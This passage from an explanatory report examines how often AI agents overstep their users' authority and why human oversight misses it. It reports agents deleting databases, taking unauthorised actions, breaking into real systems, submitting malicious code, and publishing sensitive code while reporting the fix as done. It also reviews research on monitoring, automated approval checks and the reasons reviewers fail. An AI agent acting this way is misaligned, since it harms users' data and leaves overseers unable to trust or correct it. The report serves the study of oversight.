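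Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times on models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and attitudes to safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the greater the share of its errors that were inconsistent. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Long attempts at a question were also more inconsistent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

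Averaging many answers to one question reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers. This is of little use to someone supervising an agent, because actions such as deleting a database cannot be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The three deletions fit that prediction, as far as anyone can tell from single events. But the models they tested are now old, and the tasks mostly had clear right answers. They also worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly specified goal.

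The AISI replays also complicate the prediction. They show that a failure can look erratic because it is uncommon across whole tasks, yet be almost certain once the agent reaches a particular point. Only nine of Mythos 5's 43 original runs went out of scope, but when the investigators restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, it submitted the code every time until they added an outright prohibition.

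People also usually stop checking the easy parts of a colleague's work once they have seen that colleague do the hard parts well. For the operator of an agent, though, success at hard tasks is a poor guide to how the agent will handle easy ones. The agent at PocketOS found a key, worked out how to use it and wrote a valid command to the hosting provider's system, apparently without checking what the volume contained. A junior engineer might have been unable to find the key, use it or write the command, but would probably have asked what was on the volume.

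### How often agents overstep

Lemkin had nine days of experience with his agent and Yue had several weeks. Each might have said that their agent nearly always followed instructions, but one user's experience can't establish that.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured overstepping by AI agents under controlled conditions. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions, and built 286 tasks from them. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. For example, in one task an agent may consult an online forum about a programming error but may not post there. In the simulated environment, the agent can always finish the task without overstepping,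 but nothing stops it from doing so.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination to 26.6 percent for the worst. Another language model scored the runs, and its scores matched a human's on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

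Neither skill nor extra reasoning reduced overstepping much. Three of the four models finished about 95 percent of their tasks, but across the 24 combinations, completion rates did not correlate with overstepping rates. The overstepping rate was 19.3 percent at low reasoning effort and 19.1 percent at high. Agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5 percent) than when the researchers planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). The rate was 14.0 percent in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6 percent in the others. This is only an association, and users may not handle such requests well.

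The researchers also looked at whether the same agent oversteps every time. They ran 30 of the tasks three times under each combination, and 75.7 percent of runs finished within bounds, close to the earlier 74.6 percent. A stable average is little help in predicting any single run. If an agent had an independent 19.2 percent chance of overstepping on each attempt, it would overstep at least once in three attempts 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.808³). If overstepping depended entirely on the task, the figure would remain 19.2 percent. One clean trial is much less reassuring in the first case than in the second.

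Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed what the user authorised in one of them. Their data do not support this for ordinary use, because they built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped and removed barriers that a real system might have. The rate may be too low in another way, since it counts only the actions listed in advance for each task. *DelegationBench* (2026), a related test, also points out that the study measures only overreach, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

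Developers' figures for severe actions are far lower. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during security tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. After finding a fourth that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

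| Source | What counts as bad | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A listed action the user had not authorised | 19.2% of 6,864 runs | 1 in 5 |
| AISI | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 10 of 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, first search | Unauthorised access to real systems | 3 in about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic, wider scan | The same | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

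Severity accounts for part of the difference, because breaking into a company's systems is a much more serious act than posting on a forum. The choice of denominator probably matters more. Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, even though they describe nearly the same incidents. The wider scan included training sessions, tests unrelated to security and the logs of assistant programs. A model without internet access could not have broken into anyone's systems, so those transcripts add to the total without being evidence of restraint. The scan's first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to a Claude model for review. Any incidents that either stage missed would make the reported rate too low.

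None of the four rates describes agents in everyday use. Calculating such a rate would require counting both the failures and the tasks that agents perform for real users. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception, but it doesn't include the number of tasks that went well.

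It is therefore plausible that agents almost always avoid severe actions, although nobody has measured this in ordinary use. It is doubtful that they almost always avoid smaller oversteps, at least in the kinds of situation that have caused trouble before. Users may not notice an overstep, because the agent can still do the job. In the forum task, one agent published sensitive code under the user's name and then reported the correct fix for the error. A user who checked only whether the program worked would have thought nothing was wrong.

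## Over-trust in systems that seldom fail

Summer Yue gave an AI agent access to her real inbox after it had handled a test inbox well for weeks. A good record is the usual reason for relaxing oversight, and often a sound one. But in experiments since the early 1990s, with desktop flight simulators and more recently with cars on a test track, psychologists have repeatedly found that people watch a reliable machine less closely and miss more of its failures. How much of this is a mistake is still disputed.

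### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, so a person can check rarely without being complacent. For example, nobody needs to redo a pocket calculator's sums by hand. Anyone who calls an operator complacent therefore needs some idea of how much checking would have been right.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Operators make an error of commission when they do something wrong because the machine recommended it, and an error of omission when they do nothing because no alarm sounded, even though the instruments showed a problem.

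Drivers show complacency when their satellite navigation is wrong fairly often and they stop comparing it with the road signs. A driver who reads a "road closed" sign and follows the navigation past it anyway shows automation bias. More checking would help with complacency, but the driver who read the sign already had the evidence and gave it too little weight. The two are harder to separate in practice, because a driver who never looks at the signs will also miss the "road closed" sign and drive past it.

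Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams. It can lead doctors, for example, to follow a computer's wrong advice.

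### Watching for failures in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliable automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel in a set of tanks. An automatic routine checked the system gauges for malfunctions, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

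For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88 percent or about 56 percent depending on the group. For the others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People with the switching routine caught 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 percent for those with a constant routine. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the malfunctions, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see. The participants with three tasks most likely missed them because they were attending to the two manual tasks.

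The switching routine's average performance fell between the two constant levels. But its performance kept changing, which may have reminded people that it could fail. Operators of real equipment seldom get such reminders, because manufacturers try to make performance steady.

Real equipment also fails much less often. A routine that misses one malfunction in eight would never be used in a cockpit, and the participants had dozens of chances to learn that theirs was fallible. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman therefore ran an experiment (published in 1996) in which the automation failed only once in 30 minutes. Most people who had nothing else to do noticed the failure. Only about half of those also doing the manual tasks noticed it, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early.

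Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested reliability closer to that of real systems. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and in part of the work they had to detect a single failure across three sessions. Higher reliability increased their trust and made their monitoring worse. Monitoring was also worse when the displays were more demanding. Performance declined as people gained experience with the system, which is a problem for organisations that rely on experienced staff to catch what newcomers miss.

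In two experiments of the same design, reported in the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were worse at monitoring overall. These are correlations. Trust may cause people to look away, but people who look away also see fewer failures and so have less reason to lose trust.

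Experiments with a single failure give imprecise estimates because each participant provides only one result, a hit or a miss. If ten out of 20 people notice the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. A failure every half-hour, or even one in three sessions, is also frequent compared with the one on Qantas flight 72, the only known case of its kind in 28 million flight hours. No experiment can run long enough to reproduce that rate, so any claim about how people monitor such systems extrapolates from the trend found so far, which is that people monitor less well as failures become rarer.

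### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

An obvious remedy is to make people keep looking. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tried this in three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees. Participants sat at the wheel and supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders. Within half an hour, 11 of them had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds. The car in front then swerved to reveal a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The researchers had programmed the test car to brake for the balloon by itself. One driver was asleep, and only six steered.

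In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver had about three seconds between the swerve and the collision, though the obstacle, either the balloon car or a full garbage bag, was also briefly visible before the swerve. This time, drivers received reminders whenever they looked away too long, and half the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

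The drivers also knew more about the car. Those in the second experiment read a two-page manual on its limits, and those in the third had classroom training about a week before the drive, where they were told they might have to deal with objects in the lane. The reminders eliminated very long glances away from the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it.

| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
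|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road | 7 (23%) |
| 30 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 9 (30%) |

The groups are too small to rank, but their results don't suggest that having hands on the wheel prevented collisions. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that drivers whose hands were already on the wheel did not start steering any earlier. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel during the approach, nearly half never steered and none braked.

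The drivers who crashed differed from those who didn't in what they expected the car to do. After the drive, 46 of the 76 drivers reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, and all 21 who crashed were among them. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Of those who crashed, 95 percent said they had expected the car to act. One told Victor and colleagues, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag."

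Pipkorn and colleagues suggest why trusting a car's automation might delay a driver's reaction. As a car approaches an object, the object grows in the driver's view. A driver in control reacts when it grows faster than expected, but one who expects the car to brake lets it grow further before anything seems wrong, and by then there may be no time left. Consistent with this explanation, the typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before.

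In the 1993 experiment, people who gave the gauges their full attention caught nearly every failure. Drivers on the test track also had to realise that the car was not going to act, so full attention at the critical moment wasn't enough. Similarly, a supervisor who watches every step of an automated process can see a problem and still fail to act, assuming that the system is handling it.

The drivers had been warned that the car could not avoid objects, so the failure had a known explanation. Half an hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed the warnings. But the car had met no obstacles in that time, so the drive was evidence of how well it steered and kept its distance, not of how it would handle an object in its path. Calibrated trust matches a system's reliability on the task at hand, and these drivers extended their trust from steering and keeping a distance to avoiding obstacles.

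An earlier failure did not eliminate this over-trust either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

Several features of the experiments may have inflated the number of crashes. The participants worked for the company that made the car. They were on a test track with a supervisor in the back seat, so they could reasonably assume that nobody would let them get hurt. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Participants rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have affected their ratings. Attention mattered too, since about 70 percent of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little in the half-hour before.

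None of the three experiments had a comparison group that drove manually, so they can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual and automated driving in a simulator. Drivers supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed responded to hazards significantly later than when they drove themselves, and with less time left before a collision. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe the literature on where drivers look as mixed, though they note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation.

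### More automation, harder recovery

The amount of work the machine does also matters. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes over later stages, or more of the work within a stage. A hospital system that only alerts staff to abnormal symptoms has a low degree of automation, while one that also chooses a treatment and runs the infusion pump has a high one.

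The experiments measured different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| As the degree of automation rose | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

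More automation tended to improve routine work but make recovery from failures worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. They found no intermediate level of automation that improved routine work without also hurting recovery.

The trade-off looked steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this change, the tau for recovery was −0.90. That figure rests on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the Berlin group to which two of the meta-analysis's four authors belonged. The idea is still plausible, because someone who has to choose the actions must keep following the situation and is therefore better prepared to take over.

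Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their experiments by reasonable criteria, but doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They argue that complex technologies differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should base their principles on studies of the real setting. Most of the 18 experiments used students, which adds to the doubt. None included an AI agent, which belongs at the high end of the automation scale because it chooses and carries out nearly all of its actions.

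### Is it wrong to check less?

A person who checks a reliable machine less often may be using their time well. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that the monitoring experiments could not rule this out. An operator with several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so the best strategy is to check each one according to how often something goes wrong there and how serious it would be to miss it. Even an operator who follows this strategy perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often than that.

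A serious problem with the 1993 experiment is that Parasuraman and colleagues counted missed malfunctions without an independent standard for how often people should have looked at the gauges. People detected nearly every malfunction when they had no other tasks, but a rational monitor would do the same, because looking at the gauges would not take attention away from anything else.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 to the word "complacency". After an accident, somebody can always say that the operator was complacent. If the only evidence is that the operator missed the failure, the explanation is circular and no observation could refute it. The engineers who cleared flight 72's faulty data unit in 2006 would look complacent to anyone who knew what happened two years later, but the ATSB thought the engineers had good reasons to stop investigating.

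The label can also shift blame from the design to the person. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. It notes, much as Bainbridge did about plant operators, that a sudden failure may leave the driver no time to work out what is happening.

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring how thoroughly people check a system, whether or not anything goes wrong. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey did this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, they could list the readings a person would have to inspect to confirm it, and participants inspected fewer than that. This defines "complacency" without relying on an accident, which answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection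 well. It only partly answers Moray and Inagaki's, because a complete check isn't always the best use of time when the aid is usually right and other work is waiting.

The 1993 results offer a better reply to Moray and Inagaki. People with the switching routine had the same manual tasks and still caught 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, so the workload did not force those with a constant routine down to 33 percent. Some of the constant routines missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Seldom checking such a routine is hard to defend, unless participants felt that a malfunction in a simulation didn't matter, which is possible.

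The Volvo drivers' behavior is even harder to explain as rational monitoring. The theory concerns where people direct their attention, and the drivers who crashed were already looking at the obstacle. Steering would have taken almost no extra effort. They were mistaken about what the car would do, even though they had been told otherwise.

Moray and Inagaki are right that people should check a system less as its record of reliability grows, and that a missed failure doesn't show that somebody checked too little. But the experiments suggest that people often reduce their checking more than the record justifies, and that they rely on the record in situations it doesn't cover.

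### What a check is worth

A simple rule shows how much checking is reasonable. A check pays if

failure rate × loss × hit rate > cost of the check

Suppose a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour supervises an AI agent. Each bad command costs $50,000, and checking a command catches 80 percent of the bad ones. If one command in 10,000 is bad, each check is worth 0.0001 × $50,000 × 0.8, or $4, which is four minutes of the programmer's time. If one in 100,000 is bad, each check is worth $0.40, or 24 seconds. The programmer is therefore right, not complacent, to spend a tenth as long on each command when the agent becomes ten times more reliable.

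But the rule uses an average, and risk is seldom spread evenly. Suppose that one command in 100 deletes something and that every bad command is a deletion. The overall failure rate is still one in 10,000, but among deletions it is one in 100. Checking a deletion is then worth $400, and checking any other command is worth nothing. An operator who spends four minutes on every command wastes nearly all of that time and may spend too little on the deletions.

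The failure rate is also hard to estimate from experience. An agent that fails once in 1,000 commands has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 commands without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A user who sees that clean record and guesses a rate of one in 10,000 will value each check at $4 when it is worth $40.

The hit rate also tends to fall as failures become rarer, because people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare (the low-prevalence effect). A check may therefore lose value faster than the failure rate falls. But the rule values each check separately and ignores what checking does for the operator. By Bainbridge's argument, someone who regularly looks into what a system is doing keeps the knowledge and current picture needed to take over, so a check that finds nothing can still be useful.

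Losses that cannot be undone are a more serious omission. A loss of $50,000 once in 10,000 commands averages $5 per command, but that average is only meaningful to someone who can absorb the loss and carry on, as a large company can. A small company that loses its only copy of its customers' bookings may have to close, in which case it should count the value of the whole business as the loss. If that is $5 million, a check is worth $400 even at one failure in 10,000. Keeping a backup where the agent can't reach it may be cheaper than any amount of checking. If the backup cuts the loss from $50,000 to $500, the value of each check falls from $4 to four cents.

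No such arrangement can restore a life, and people disagree about whether to put a price on one at all. The people at risk also often don't pay for the checking. An airline pays to test a data unit for another day, but if it skips the test, its passengers bear much of the risk. A rule that compares the two sums doesn't account for whether the passengers would accept that risk.

An unexplained failure makes the risk even harder to estimate, because the operator can't tell whether the next action is as safe as the long record suggests or whether the conditions that produced the failure are still present. If engineers knew that the fault occurred only in one mode or after one kind of command, the operator could raise the estimated failure rate for those cases alone.

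## Reviewing every action and missing the rare bad one

The Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle were looking at it, but they expected the car to deal with it. Radiologists reading mammograms and programmers approving an agent's commands one at a time are less likely to make that mistake, because nothing happens until they decide. They still miss bad items, because attention fades over time and people searching for something rare look less thoroughly and require more evidence before they report it.

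### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

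Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or on about 1 percent of its movements, it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Some participants received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and they improved sharply. Telling others that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more skips made no difference.

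Most later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Some used much more complicated displays and found little decline over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. People also detect fewer signals when the uneventful items arrive faster, even if the same share of items are signals. If an AI agent asks for approval twice as often, people may therefore review its requests less accurately, though these experiments used simple lights and sounds rather than commands.

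As a session goes on, people report fewer signals but also raise fewer false alarms, so the decline is often not a failure to see the signals. The National Academies suggest that participants may be learning how rare signals are and becoming less willing to report one. The ability to tell signals from other events seems to fall mainly when the task is very demanding, such as when signals are faint or events come quickly.

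### When the searcher has all the time they need

Mackworth's pointer skipped and moved on, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss the skip. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves to the next one. But even with unlimited time, searchers find rare targets less reliably than common ones.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of displays did. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage X-rays, skin lesions and road hazards.

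*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test with experts, which took place in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They added the images so gradually that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added image. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 images in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

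The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 percent) in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20 percent compared with 27 percent in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so something else could have caused the gap. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists in the clinic believed they were reading real patients' images. Fatigue is also unlikely, because they did better in the long sitting. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because filling half a clinic's list with cancers would reveal the study to the radiologists, and a laboratory test with cancers in 1 percent of cases would need thousands of normal images.

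How often people spot a particular kind of target also depends on how rare that kind is. Players of a phone game called Airport Scanner searched simulated luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. They spotted 27 percent of those rare items, compared with 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players had little at stake, but the data cover millions of searches. This suggests that someone who regularly catches an agent's common mistakes may still overlook a kind they have hardly ever seen.

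### Why the search changes

Researchers commonly explain the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence a searcher needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, searchers need more evidence and give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies of baggage screening support the idea that they give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look at fewer objects in each bag as threats become rarer.

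*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were much less willing to report them, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in willingness to report, so journals may have favoured striking results, and the true shift may be smaller than the average across studies.

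Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when searchers learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer who approves commands gets similar feedback when a command runs and the work continues, but it can be misleading because a harmful command may also run without an error message. Radiologists seldom get such quick feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate the effect for them. When targets become rarer and there is no feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes shift the other way and start counting milder cases, but this has not happened reliably in visual search.

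Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10 and 50 percent of displays and attribute most misses to drifting attention. The two explanations are hard to separate using only overall hit and false-alarm rates, because both rates fall when someone answers "nothing there" without looking, and can fall in much the same way when someone looks carefully but demands more evidence.

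### When missing most targets is the best strategy

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to analyse such decisions, explains why a sensible checker might miss most rare targets. It assumes that each item gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is bad. Some good items look suspicious and some bad ones look innocent, so the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference in evidence between the average bad item and the average good item, in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the checker raises a flag. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

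To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the checker should flag an item when

likelihood ratio > (share of good items × cost of a false alarm) / (share of bad items × cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the item were bad than if it were good. Suppose the evidence from good and bad items follows bell curves of equal width and d′ is 2. The best criterion then lies 1 + ½ ln(R) standard deviations above the average good item, where R is the right-hand side of the rule.

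If half the items are bad and both kinds of error are equally serious, R is 1 and the criterion is 1, halfway between the two averages. The checker catches 84 percent of bad items and wrongly flags 16 percent of good ones. If only 1 percent of items are bad, R is 99 and the criterion rises to 3.3. The average bad item is at 2, so the checker catches only about 10 percent of bad items.

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a strict criterion is better than the old one, even though it sounds negligent. Among 10,000 items of which 100 are bad, the strict checker makes about 95 errors, nearly all of them misses. A checker who kept the old criterion would miss only 16 bad items but wrongly flag 1,571 good ones. Someone who never flagged anything would make 100 errors.

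Errors seldom cost the same, however, and a higher cost for misses moves the criterion back down.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Bad items caught | Good items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 44% | 1.6% |

When 1 percent of actions are bad, a miss that costs 99 times as much as a false alarm exactly offsets their rarity. The same holds for the programmer whose agent issues one bad command in 10,000, if each bad command loses $50,000 and wrongly stopping a good one wastes five minutes, or $5. A miss then costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 would minimize losses by stopping about one good command in six. Few people would tolerate that many interruptions, and the only other way to catch more bad commands is to get better at distinguishing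 them from good ones.

### How closely people follow the theory

The mammography results show that radiologists became stricter when the base rate fell from 50 percent in the laboratory to 1 percent in the clinic, but by far less than the theory predicts. If the consequences of errors stayed the same, R should have risen 99-fold. The value of R that would make the radiologists' criterion optimal, calculated from their hit and false-alarm rates, only doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.2.

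The radiologists' decisions in the clinic were right for someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, while their decisions in the laboratory were right for someone who considers it less than twice as bad. How bad the two errors were relative to each other may really have differed, because no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory readings. The radiologists may also have settled on a way of reading mammograms and adjusted it only a little.

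Their sensitivity also seems to have been lower in the clinic, with a d′ of about 1.4 compared with 1.8. Misses rose from 12 to 30 percent, but would have risen to only about 17 percent if the criterion alone had changed. A shorter search could account for the rest of the increase, since people can't recognise a cancer they never look at. But with only 50 cancers and 50 normal images, the estimates of d′ are rough, and the larger body of research found no consistent change in d′.

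Knowing that a miss is serious helps only a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more of the rare targets when those targets earned a higher reward, but rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article on Wolfe's experiments, says people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect more of the rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

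### Approving an agent's commands

An approval prompt is a request that the user allow one action before an AI agent takes it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test is to plant a command that the reviewer should refuse.

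Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

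Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check blocked 937 commands and the testers blocked six more, for a total of 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the check therefore raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They blocked only six, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch.

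The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing a dangerous command may have clicked fastest from the start.

Even so, 5 percent is very low. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3 percent of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to block a dangerous command than a harmless one. A strict criterion for blocking can't explain that, because a reviewer who applied one and was still reading would approve nearly all the harmless commands but block the most obviously dangerous ones. More likely, many of the testers had stopped reading.

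They had little reason to continue. The code and data weren't theirs, so missing a dangerous command did them no harm, while every refusal slowed their work. Approving everything was close to their best strategy under the signal detection rule. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer working on a live customer database has far more to lose and might do much better, so the 13.6 percent figure is poor evidence of how often such a developer would catch a dangerous command.

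Anthropic published the test to support making the automated check the default in its own product. It gave no false-alarm rates for either the testers or the check, so the comparison of their hit rates is incomplete, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved commands themselves, 6.3 percent of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. With the automated check, 2.4 percent did. These people were working on their own projects, so the objection about stakes does not apply. But they had chosen which mode to use, so the tasks may have differed between modes, and another model graded the harm. Both percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are far more likely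 than ordinary ones to contain something harmful.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes for approval, compared with 3 percent of prompts for single actions. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, and they have few plans to read. Plans also need changing much more often than commands need blocking, so the low-prevalence effect predicts that people will look at them more carefully. But users often reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, which doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step in it.

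### Checking finished work

Many users inspect only the finished result, not the individual commands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks in which an AI agent wrote a function. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

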